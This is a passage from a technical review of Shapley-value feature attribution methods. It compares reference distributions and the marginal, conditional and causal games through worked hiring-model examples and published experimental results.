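Proposition 1 shows where the gap comes from. The two features get equal attributions when the reference is $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$. When the reference is a man who lifts badly, $(1,0)$, lifting gets all the credit, and when it is a woman who lifts well, $(0,1)$, sex does. The gap is therefore the probability of $(1,0)$ minus the probability of $(0,1)$, which equals the share of men minus the share of good lifters, or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The product distribution has the same shares, so it gives the same gap. The uniform distribution gives no gap because both shares are 0.5.

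Merrick and Taly describe the general effect as too little attribution for features whose values are common in the data. This effect also appears in $f_{male}$, which uses only sex. Under the input distribution, a man's attribution for sex is 0.1, because only women score differently from him and they make up 10% of the references. A woman's is −0.9. Under the uniform distribution, the two attributions are 0.5 and −0.5.

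This effect doesn't require features to be correlated or to interact. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, the model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. If both are 2 in the explained input, their attributions are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$, so the feature with the rarer value gets more credit. In general, averaging over references preserves symmetry between two features only if the reference distribution is also symmetric in them.

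Merrick and Taly call the unequal attributions for $f_{both}$ an artifact of the input distribution. Whether they are a fault depends on what the attributions are meant to explain. If the company wants to know what separates this applicant from its other applicants, lifting ability should get most of the credit, since nine in ten of the others are also men. But if an auditor wants to know how heavily the model relies on sex, the attribution of 0.05 to sex is badly misleading, because $f_{both}$ rejects every woman.

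### Features that the model ignores

A feature is irrelevant to a model if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features. Proposition 2 in Merrick and Taly states that such a feature gets an attribution of zero under every reference distribution $D$.

To prove this, take any reference input $r$ and any coalition $S$ without the irrelevant feature $i$. The composite inputs for $S$ and $S \cup \{i\}$ agree on every feature except $i$, so the model gives them the same output. The payoff never changes when $i$ joins, so $i$ gets zero in the single-reference game. By Proposition 1, its attribution under $D$ is an average of these zeros and is therefore also zero.

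For $f_{male}$, lifting ability gets zero under all the distributions in the table, despite its correlation with sex. The proposition is therefore useful for checking software. If a chart shows a nonzero attribution for a feature that the model certainly ignores, either the software used a game outside this family or its estimator introduced an error. A feature that the model uses also gets zero if every reference has the same value for it as the explained input, or if its positive and negative single-reference attributions cancel out.

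### IME and the uniform distribution

IME is the oldest of these methods. In its first version, Štrumbelj and Kononenko retrained the classifier for every subset of features. Their 2010 paper, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, replaced the retraining with averages over feature values, so the method needs only one trained classifier. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, presents its values as an extension of IME.

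Changing interacting features one at a time can make them all appear irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to avoid this weakness, which unary QII also has. Their example is a model that computes the OR of two binary inputs, both equal to 1, where hiding either input leaves the result at 1. IME hides every subset of the inputs. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the expected result is 3/4 when both inputs are hidden and 1 when at least one is known to be 1. Revealing one input or both therefore raises the expectation by 1/4.

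Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the Shapley value from interactions. They define the interaction of a set of features as the change the set produces beyond the contributions of all its smaller subsets. In the OR example, the separate contributions add up to 1/2 but the joint change is only 1/4, so the interaction is −1/4. They then divide each interaction equally among the features involved, because it wouldn't exist without all of them. Each input in the example gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. They prove that this procedure always gives the Shapley values of the game.

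The 2010 definition averages over every combination of possible feature values with equal weight. Štrumbelj and Kononenko say they "assume uniform distribution of feature values" because they are equally interested in each value's contribution and don't want to assume in advance that some values matter more.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give a more general definition. The analyst supplies a distribution $p$, in which the features must be independent, and the method weights each reference input by its probability under $p$. Their algorithm, however, selects a reference input "at random" from the feature space without specifying a distribution. Merrick and Taly find it somewhat unclear whether IME uses the uniform distribution or the input distribution, and they assume the uniform one when computing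 their numbers for IME. Sundararajan and Najmi also describe the later version as assuming uniform, independent features. The formula also allows a third choice, the product distribution, which results if the analyst takes $p$ from the data and keeps the independence requirement.

The independence requirement has a practical benefit. Suppose we average feature $i$'s attribution over all inputs in which it has the value $q$. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that the result is

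$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(Z_1, \ldots, q, \ldots, Z_d)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(Z)\right],$$

where $Z$ is a draw from $p$ and $q$ takes the place of $Z_i$. This is much cheaper to compute than the separate attributions, and they use it to plot a feature's average contribution at each of its values. It works because a mixture of two independent draws from a product distribution is itself a draw from that distribution. For $f_{both}$ under the product distribution, good lifters who are men get 0.075 for "male" and other men get 0.025. Half the men are good lifters in this distribution, so the average is 0.05, which matches the formula's 0.5 − 0.45. Under the input distribution the formula would give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although the attributions of the men in the data average 0.028.

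The uniform distribution gives the most intuitive numbers for the two moving-company models, but it can give strange ones for real data. Merrick and Taly compared the games on three models made of gradient-boosted decision trees, each with five features. One model predicts hourly bicycle rentals and one the probability of a high income (the Adult data again). The third predicts whether a borrower from Lending Club, a loan company, will default. They explained one prediction from each, and the rows here show how some of the results changed:

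| | Input | Product | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rentals:** base value | 151 | 141 | 128 |
| Temperature | 47 | 50 | 60 |
| Humidity | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| **Income:** base value | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Capital gain | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.79 |
| Marital status | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| **Default:** base value | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

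In the income model, drawing references from a uniform distribution gives almost all the attribution to capital gain. The person whose prediction is being explained had no capital gain, and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. But a uniform draw from a continuous range is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every reference has a capital gain. The model associates that with a very high income, and the person therefore appears unusual for lacking one.

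The choice between the input and product distributions mattered far less. Across all five features, the attributions differed by at most 0.02 in the income model and 0.01 in the default model. In the rental model, the largest difference was 3 rentals, for the hour of the day, and the confidence intervals of the two estimates (up to ±2.5 each) overlap. Three predictions are too few to establish a general rule, and the differences could be larger in a model with strong interactions between correlated features.

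For continuous features, the analyst must also choose a range and a scale for the uniform distribution. A uniform distribution over income isn't uniform over the logarithm of income, so two analysts can get different attributions from equivalent versions of the same model. Their attributions can also differ if only one of them includes a job category that no applicant has. An IME attribution is hard to interpret unless the analyst reports these choices.

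### Whether QII draws absent features together

Merrick and Taly say that QII uses the product distribution, as do Sundararajan and Najmi, who call it "contrived". However, the QII authors' copy of their paper supports a different reading, in which QII samples the features jointly.

There, Datta and colleagues define the distribution for replacing a set of features $S$ as

$$\tilde{\pi}(x, u_S) = \pi(x)\,\pi_S(u_S).$$

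Here $\pi$ is the input distribution, $x$ is the original input and $u_S$ contains the replacement values. The function $\pi_S$ gives the probability of a combination of values for the features in $S$, which according to the text are drawn from their joint distribution. If the features were drawn independently, the last factor would be $\prod_{i \in S} \pi_i(u_i)$, the product of a separate probability for each feature. Datta and colleagues also want a set of features to behave like a single feature, which requires keeping the correlations within the set.

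Their formula for estimating a set's influence on one person's outcome is consistent with this, because it takes all the replacement values from the same record in the data. Their statement that the influences on the probability that a person keeps the decision she received add up to the share of the population with a different decision is also consistent with it. In the moving company example, half of all applicants get a different decision from the applicant $(1,1)$ under $f_{both}$. The attributions add up to 0.5 if QII draws the features jointly, but to 0.55 if it draws them separately.

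One sentence in the same copy may explain the product reading. Datta and colleagues write that they consider only interventions "drawn independently from the priors of the given input". This could mean that the replacement values are independent of each other, or that they are independent of the values they replace, which is true whether or not the product reading is correct.

The definition, the estimation formula and the total together make the joint reading more convincing. If it is right, then by the argument from dual games, QII's Shapley-averaged attributions for an individual score equal those of KernelSHAP's game, which are 0.05 and 0.45 for $f_{both}$. Merrick and Taly's 0.075 and 0.475 are correct for the product game but not for QII as this copy defines it.

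The two readings can give different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two binary features, where half the inputs are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$. The average output is 0.5 under the input distribution and 0.25 under the product of the marginals. For the input $(1,1)$, each feature therefore gets 0.25 (half of 0.5) under the input distribution and 0.375 (half of 0.75) under the product of the marginals. Unary QII isn't affected, because it replaces only one feature. Anyone comparing Shapley-averaged QII with KernelSHAP should check in the code whether the replacement values for several features come from the same record.

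### Baseline Shapley and its uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley values of a single-reference game Baseline Shapley, and the version that averages over a distribution Random Baseline Shapley. They also prove a uniqueness theorem with axioms about the model itself. In this theorem, an attribution method takes a model $f$, an explained input $x$ and a reference input $r$, and returns one number per feature.

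| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Dummy | A feature that the model ignores gets zero. |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Symmetry | If the model treats two features identically, and they have equal values in $x$ and equal values in $r$, they get equal attributions. |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units or its zero point, with a matching change in the model, leaves the attributions unchanged. |
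| Demand monotonicity | If the model's output never falls when a feature rises, the feature's attribution doesn't fall when its value in $x$ rises. |

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all five, subject to some technical conditions. It also satisfies efficiency, so its attributions add up to $f(x) - f(r)$.

The last two axioms are necessary because features can take many values, whereas a player in Shapley's original setting is either present or absent. With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy dummy, linearity, symmetry and efficiency. Integrated gradients, a method for differentiable models, is one of them, but it does not satisfy demand monotonicity.

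The proof converts an attribution problem into problems about sharing costs, in which each person demands some quantity of a service and the total cost never falls as demand rises. It has three steps:

1. Shift each feature so that its reference value is 0, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its value in $x$ isn't negative. By affine scale invariance, the attributions stay the same.
2. Add a linear function $L$ to the model, steep enough that $f + L$ never falls when a feature rises. The original model is the difference between $f + L$ and $L$, so by linearity its attributions are the difference between theirs.
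3. Apply a theorem by Friedman and Moulin, two economists, to each of these functions. It shows that only one way of sharing costs satisfies the axioms, and this way corresponds to Baseline Shapley.

The second step needs a limit on how steeply the model's output can fall, so Sundararajan and Najmi assume bounded derivatives. Their proof doesn't directly cover decision trees and yes-or-no decisions, which have sudden jumps, but an analyst can still compute Baseline Shapley values for them.

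The theorem suits users of attributions better than Shapley's original theorem does, because its axioms are about the model whose output they want to explain. For example, a feature is not a dummy merely because the applicant and the reference have the same value for it. But users must still choose the reference input $r$, so two analysts can both use the method that the theorem uniquely justifies and report different attributions for the same applicant.

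Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful. Someone refused a loan can get a high-school diploma but can't become younger. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets zero attribution and the whole difference goes to features she might be able to change. However, she has to choose the reference and keep it in mind when reading the result. Matching the reference to the applicant on a trait like age or sex would be a poor choice for a discrimination audit. If a male applicant to the moving company is compared with a male reference, his sex always gets zero attribution, even under $f_{male}$.

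If no single reference is clearly better than the others, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over a distribution of references, but the analyst then has to choose the distribution.

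## Choosing whether absent features depend on present ones

Suppose the moving company's analyst treats a good lifter's sex as absent. In the marginal game, she draws the replacement from all applicants and gets a woman 10% of the time, even though no woman in the data is a good lifter. In the conditional game, she draws only from applicants who match the explained input on the present features, so the replacement is always a man:

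$$v_{cond}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Here $X$ is a random applicant. The value of both games is the average output when every feature is absent and the prediction when every feature is present. Their attributions therefore add up to the same total, and the choice between the games affects only how that total is divided among the features.

If the features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the absent ones, and the games coincide for every model. Only independence guarantees this, but particular models can give equal attributions even when features are dependent. In a linear model, for example, it is enough that the present features don't shift the expected values of the absent ones. Sarpong and Commey therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that the games agree only under independence.

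### The definition of SHAP and what the software computes

Lundberg and Lee take two steps from their conditional definition of SHAP values to a payoff that is easier to compute. With $\bar{S}$ for the absent features, these are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar{S}} \mid X_S = x_S}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar{S}}}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right].$$

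The equality only spells out the definition. The approximation relies on the assumption that features are independent. It drops the condition $X_S = x_S$, which turns the conditional game into the marginal one.

KernelSHAP uses the simplified payoff, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out. The SHAP documentation, according to *Causal SHAP* (2025), also presents the marginal expectation as an approximation of the conditional one. (The package's explainer for tree models once aimed at the conditional game, but Janzing and colleagues note that its developers have since changed it.)

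If the features are dependent, anyone who reports KernelSHAP values and cites the 2017 definition is describing a quantity that the software didn't compute.

### Why an ignored feature gets credit

For the applicant $(1,1)$, the conditional game has these payoffs:

| Features present | $f_{male}$ | $f_{both}$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| male | 1 | 0.556 |
| good lifter | 1 | 1 |
| male, good lifter | 1 | 1 |

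The 0.556 is the share of men who are good lifters, five out of nine. Merrick and Taly's resulting attributions are 0.05 for each feature under $f_{male}$, and 0.028 for "male" and 0.472 for "good lifter" under $f_{both}$.

Lifting ability gets half of the credit, even though $f_{male}$ doesn't use it, because all good lifters in the data are men. When "good lifter" joins first, it implies that the applicant is male, so the expected score rises from 0.9 to 1. When it joins after "male", the expected score is already 1 and doesn't change. Its attribution is the average of these two changes, 0.05.

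In general, the conditional payoff is the prediction of the model's output with the smallest mean squared error, given only the present features. (Olsen and Christensen (2026) use this property to estimate the payoff in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*.) The attributions therefore measure how much knowing each value helps predict the output, whether or not the model uses that value. Under $f_{male}$, a woman who lifts badly gets −0.85 for her sex and −0.05 for her lifting, although better lifting would not have changed her score. Merrick and Taly consider such results misleading for questions of fairness, because equal attributions suggest that $f_{male}$ uses both features equally.

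The attributions also depend on which features the analyst includes. If she includes only sex, it gets the full 0.1 under $f_{male}$. Adding lifting ability halves this, although the model and the applicant are the same. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) observed this effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, so it received no credit in the marginal game. It did receive credit in the conditional game, where including it reduced the relative importance of the other features.

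Sundararajan and Najmi present a related example as a failure of linearity. They add two models that each use a different feature. Explaining each model with only its own feature gives attributions of about 22.5 and 4, but in the combined model each feature gets about 13.25. Linearity holds in the conditional game if the list of features stays fixed, so the example shows why the list should not change between models.

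Giving credit to a feature that the model does not use can be helpful. Chen and colleagues point out that after developers remove a sensitive feature, a model may still rely on it indirectly through correlated inputs. Conditional attributions can reveal this, although Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis can too.

### Estimating the conditional payoffs

With two binary features, an analyst can read the conditional payoffs off a table, but real data make them harder to compute. The most direct method, which Sundararajan and Najmi analyse, averages the model's outputs over the rows of data whose present features have the same values as in the input being explained. Each feature added to the present set leaves fewer matching rows to average.

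Averaging predictions over the rows that match the present features fails when features are continuous, because two people rarely have exactly the same blood pressure or income. If every value in the explained input is unique in the data, only that input's own row matches once any feature is present. The first feature to join then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the base value, and the others get zero. Averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share of that difference, regardless of the model.

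Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. Seven of the model's ten features had a coefficient of zero, but the conditional game assigned them nonzero attributions. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. Counting near matches as matches reduces this sensitivity, but the attributions changed when they widened the match from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and they found no clear way to choose the width.

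Most practical methods therefore model the dependence between features. Olsen and Christensen divide them into two families. Some draw the absent values from an estimated conditional distribution, for example a multivariate normal distribution or a trained generative model, and average the model's outputs. Others train a regression to predict the model's output from the present features alone. In an earlier comparison that they cite, training a separate regression for each coalition was usually the most accurate, but training thousands of regressions takes a long time.

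Olsen and Christensen avoid the training by using TabPFN, a neural network that has already learned from more than 100 million synthetic tables and can make predictions for a new table straight away. In a simulation with eight features, it was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assume normally distributed features did even better, but the simulated features were normal, and these methods became notably worse when the features were not.

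For real data nobody knows the correct payoffs. Olsen and Christensen instead measured the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated payoff, averaged over coalitions and people. Lower is better, but even perfect estimates don't reach zero, because the present features alone don't determine the prediction. The table shows the best result for each type of method, with separate regressions for each coalition:

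| Data | Average correlation | Marginal payoffs | TabPFN | Tree-based regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (8 features) | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.213 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Wine (11) | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Adult (14) | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

The marginal payoffs approximate the conditional ones very poorly when features are strongly correlated, as in the abalone data. This counts against the independence assumption in the SHAP paper, but not against the marginal game itself, which isn't meant to approximate the conditional game.

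Olsen and Christensen conclude that where TabPFN isn't the best method, it is only slightly worse. Their wine results don't support this, because TabPFN was much closer to the marginal payoffs than to the best tree-based regression. The wine model was a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and Olsen and Christensen recommend estimating the payoffs with a regression that resembles the model. On the full abalone data, TabPFN's error was 3.3% lower than that of the best earlier method, and it took 4 minutes rather than 12 hours, although it ran on a graphics processor and the other method didn't.

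*shapr* (2025) describes a package that computes conditional Shapley values in R and Python. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator for continuous features that uses copulas, which describe the dependence between features separately from each feature's distribution.

All these methods use a model of the data as well as the model that the analyst wants to explain. Two analysts with the same predictor and data can therefore get different attributions if they model the dependence between features differently.

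### Two meanings of "interventional"

Causal inference distinguishes between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that one of the company's applicants lifts well, we can infer that he is a man, but training an applicant to lift well doesn't change the applicant's sex. Judea Pearl writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting the features in $S$ to the values $x_S$.

Papers on attribution use this notation for two different games. For Janzing and colleagues, the analyst sets the inputs of the model. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the values that somebody types into the computer. Changing the entry for lifting ability has no effect on the entry for sex, whatever the relation between the characteristics themselves. The other entries therefore keep their usual distribution:

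$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right].$$

This is the marginal game with the input distribution, because the absent inputs also keep their correlations with one another. The only causal knowledge it needs is that the inputs determine the output. Janzing and colleagues say that Datta and colleagues' work on QII already contained these ideas in a more general form.

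Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, set the features in the world instead. In their causal game, an absent feature changes if it is an effect of a present one, and otherwise stays as it was. The payoff is

$$v_{causal}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X_{\bar{S}}, x_S) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right],$$

where the distribution of $X_{\bar{S}}$ now comes from a causal graph of the features. They chose the word "causal" because "interventional" already referred to the marginal game.

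Suppose that sex influences lifting ability in the company's data and that nothing else influences both. Setting "male" then raises the chance of good lifting from 0.5 to 0.556, as in the conditional game. Setting "good lifter" leaves the share of men at 0.9, as in the marginal game. For $f_{both}$, the causal attributions are 0.078 for "male" and 0.422 for "good lifter", so "male" gets more than in the marginal game (0.05) or the conditional game (0.028).

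Chen and colleagues write the marginal payoff as an expectation given $do(S)$, and Heskes and colleagues write the causal payoff in almost the same way. Readers can't tell from the formula alone which payoff an author means, so they have to check whether the payoff lets the absent features change with the present ones.

### One case under all three games

A linear model with two features makes the differences easy to calculate. Both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. $X_1$ causes $X_2$, and nothing else connects them. The explained input is $(1,1)$. The base value is 0 and the prediction is 1, both for the model $f = x_1$ and for the model $f = x_2$, so only the payoffs with one feature present can differ:

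| Model | Game | Only $x_1$ present | Only $x_2$ present | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | Marginal | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| $f = x_1$ | Causal | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| $f = x_1$ | Conditional | 1 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| $f = x_2$ | Marginal | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| $f = x_2$ | Causal | 0.8 | 1 | (0.4, 0.6) |
| $f = x_2$ | Conditional | 0.8 | 1 | (0.4, 0.6) |

Each 0.8 is the expected value of one feature when the other equals 1. In the conditional game for $f = x_1$, the first feature gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.2) = 0.6$ and the second gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0) = 0.4$.

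The causal game gives the conditional answer for the model that uses only $X_2$ and the marginal answer for the model that uses only $X_1$. Raising $X_1$ raises $X_2$, so $X_1$ gets credit in the first model, but raising $X_2$ does not change $X_1$, so $X_2$ gets no credit in the second. The causal game can therefore also credit a feature that the model ignores, but only if that feature influences one that the model uses.

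Heskes and colleagues divide each attribution into a direct effect, which comes from replacing the feature's own value, and an indirect effect, which comes from the resulting change in the absent features. In the causal game, the 0.4 that $X_1$ gets under $f = x_2$ is entirely indirect. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects.

In a linear model, the marginal attributions are $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ regardless of how the features are correlated, but in the conditional game correlated features share credit. Chen and colleagues give the example of $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, where the features have means of 0. If the features are independent, both games give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ instead have a correlation of 0.8, their conditional attributions are 2.4 and 2.6.

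### Correlation does not determine the causal game

A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with several causal explanations. Heskes and colleagues compare four of them for a model that uses only the second feature. With the numbers from the example, their formulas give these attributions for $f = x_2$:

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
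| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A common cause | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Each influences the other | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |

The four cases have the same distribution of features, so the analyst cannot determine which row applies from any amount of data on these two features. The causal game requires this information, unlike the marginal and conditional games. Assuming the wrong direction for the effect changes the causal game's attribution of $X_1$ from 0.4 to 0 or from 0 to 0.4.

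The last column shows asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019. They keep the conditional game but average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. The root cause then gets all the credit for an indirect effect. Asymmetric values don't satisfy the symmetry axiom, and they are sensitive to causal links that have zero strength. Heskes and colleagues show this sensitivity with XOR, a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and uniform and the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst merely declares that the first feature precedes the second, the attributions change to 0 and 1/2.

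*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) treats symmetric and asymmetric Shapley values as identical in the marginal game. This is correct for linear models but not for XOR with independent inputs. Independence makes the marginal and conditional games coincide, but restricting the feature orders still changes the result.

Heskes and colleagues use a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., to argue for the causal game. The model's inputs describe the long-term trend, the season and the weather. They compare October 10 and December 3, 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees, which is low for October but high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The marginal attributions were almost the same for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. In the asymmetric attributions, more of the credit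 went to the season, and in the causal ones, both received credit.

They prefer the causal result because people tend to explain an event by contrasting it with what would be normal in the circumstances. They say user studies would have to confirm this claim about human intuition. To compute the attributions, they needed only a partial causal order (trend, then season, then weather) and, for each group of features that share a place in that order, a decision about whether a common cause or mutual influence explains their correlation. They also assumed that the features were normally distributed.

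*Causal SHAP* tries to infer the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for causal discovery, and then estimates the strength of the effects. This helps only when the data are enough to determine the direction of an effect, and in the two-feature example they aren't.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that the causal game credits a feature for the part of its value that comes from its causes. For $f = x_2$, they argue, knowing $X_1 = 1$ leads us to expect $X_2 = 0.8$, so only 0.2 is due to $X_2$. Their method, DAG-SHAP, uses the arrows of the causal graph as players instead of the features. An arrow into a feature must join before the arrows out of it, and each feature gets the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows. In this example, $X_1$ gets 0.8 and $X_2$ gets 0.2.

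These are also the asymmetric values, but the two methods can differ when features interact. For XOR with a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second, DAG-SHAP gives 1/6 and 1/3. These are closer to the symmetric result than the asymmetric values of 0 and 1/2 are, but the arrow still changes the attributions despite having no effect. Sun and colleagues report that DAG-SHAP is the only one of eight methods to satisfy four properties they consider essential. Some of these properties restate their objections to the other methods, so the comparison won't persuade readers who don't already share those objections.

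### The dispute over inputs that never occur

Suppose the company has a third model, $f_{lift}$, which hires every good lifter regardless of sex. It disagrees with $f_{both}$ only about women who lift well, and the company's data contain no such women. The two models make identical decisions about every applicant in the data. At $(1,1)$ their attributions are:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
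| $f_{both}$ | (0.05, 0.45) | (0.028, 0.472) |
| $f_{lift}$ | (0, 0.5) | (0.028, 0.472) |

The conditional game is the same for the models because it uses only their outputs for inputs that occur. The marginal game differs between them only because it also uses their outputs for the off-distribution input $(0,1)$.

An auditor would want to know the difference, since $f_{both}$ would reject a woman who lifts well if one applied. But if the company had trained a complicated model on these data, the model's score for such a woman might be an accident of training, and the marginal attributions would reflect it. Off-distribution queries also create a security risk, because a model's owner can exploit them to hide the model's reliance on a feature.

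Aas, Jullum and Løland argued in 2019 that the marginal game can produce incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated, and they developed estimators for the conditional game. According to Chen and colleagues, Frye and colleagues complained that the marginal game evaluates models on "impossible data points". *shapr* argues that the model was never trained on such combinations of feature values, so its output for them has little practical relevance. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

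The argument from probability is sound if a payoff is meant to be the expected output for an applicant about whom we know only some facts. Someone who knows that an applicant lifts well should use that when guessing the applicant's sex. Janzing and colleagues instead want the payoff to show what happens when somebody changes the model's inputs, and the correlation between lifting and sex is irrelevant to that question. They say the marginal expectation was the right choice from the start and call efforts to replace it with better conditional estimates "conceptually flawed".

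They support this view with experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly picked four features from smartphone motion data, trained a model to predict one from the other three, and compared marginal and conditional attributions with the attribution they took as correct, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The marginal attributions had much smaller errors, but this formula is itself the marginal attribution of a linear model. The experiment therefore shows how much the two games can differ on real data, but not which is right.

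Their conceptual argument is stronger. If the aim is to explain how a model computes its output, a feature the model ignores should get zero attribution, and the conditional game doesn't ensure this. Critics of off-distribution queries can answer only by rejecting that aim or by saying that nobody needs an explanation of behaviour that never occurs in practice.

### True to the model or true to the data

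Chen and colleagues argue that neither game is preferable in general. They recommend the marginal game for attributions that should be "true to the model" and the conditional game for attributions that should be "true to the data", and test each in an application.

The first application uses a logistic regression trained on Lending Club data to predict loan default. Each applicant's features were ranked by their marginal Shapley values and, separately, by their conditional ones. Up to ten features were then set to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, which sometimes placed features with little or no effect on the model near the top.

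This outcome was almost inevitable because, for the log-odds of a logistic regression, the marginal attribution is exactly the change that results from setting a feature to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature while the others stay the same. An applicant who raises her income may well change her debts and credit score too, and she would need a causal model to predict the effect of those changes.

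The second application is finding genes that affect a cancer patient's response to drugs. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They trained a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. The lasso may have selected the wrong gene from a group, but the conditional game gives some credit to the others.

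Chen and colleagues achieved a similar result without the conditional game by changing the model. They trained an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and its marginal attributions also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso's marginal attributions did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculations for the lasso took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore choose a more suitable model instead of a different game. Neither choice establishes causes, since a gene can get credit merely because it is correlated with one that matters.

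Chen and colleagues add that the marginal game is the best choice for most applications, because the usual aim is to explain the model itself. They also suggest avoiding the dispute by rewriting the features as independent underlying factors where possible, since both games then give the same attributions and the queries remain realistic.

I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also from 2020. They argue that each fix to the method adds new complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. The marginal game requires queries that may be meaningless, while the conditional game requires a model of the data and gives credit to features that the predictor ignores. Chen and colleagues reply that having two games is not a flaw if each can be used to answer a question that somebody has.

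In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics proposed a compromise. Two of them had co-written the paper by Janzing and colleagues. Their method draws the absent features as in the marginal game but discards every composite input that falls outside a region of plausible data, so the attributions can't depend on the model's behaviour outside that region.

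In the moving company, the region contains every combination except $(0,1)$. At $(1,1)$, $f_{both}$ and $f_{lift}$ have the same attributions: 0 for "male" and 0.5 for "good lifter". For $f_{male}$, each feature gets 0.05, as in the conditional game, because discarding $(0,1)$ leaves only men among the good lifters. In this example, the restriction removes the implausible query, but the feature that $f_{male}$ ignores gets credit again, and the attributions no longer show that $f_{both}$ would reject a woman who lifts well. With continuous features, the analyst must also estimate where the region of plausible data ends.

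## Choosing, sampling and summarising reference inputs

In the marginal game, the moving company's analyst doesn't have to draw the replacement values from all applicants. She could draw them only from the applicants the company hired, or only from women. Merrick and Taly argue that she should make this choice deliberately, because it determines which question the attributions answer. They call their procedure "formulate, approximate, explain":

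1. Formulate a question that contrasts the explained input with a group of references, such as "Why did the model reject this applicant when it accepted those?"
2. Draw references from that group and compute or approximate the Shapley values of each single-reference game.
3. Summarise the resulting attributions, including how much they vary from one reference to another.

The methods they compare report only the mean, and the references behind it are often whatever background data the software received.

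### Asking a contrastive question

The procedure relies on psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. What counts as normal depends on who is asking. If grading software gives a student a B+, Merrick and Taly would compare her work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions.

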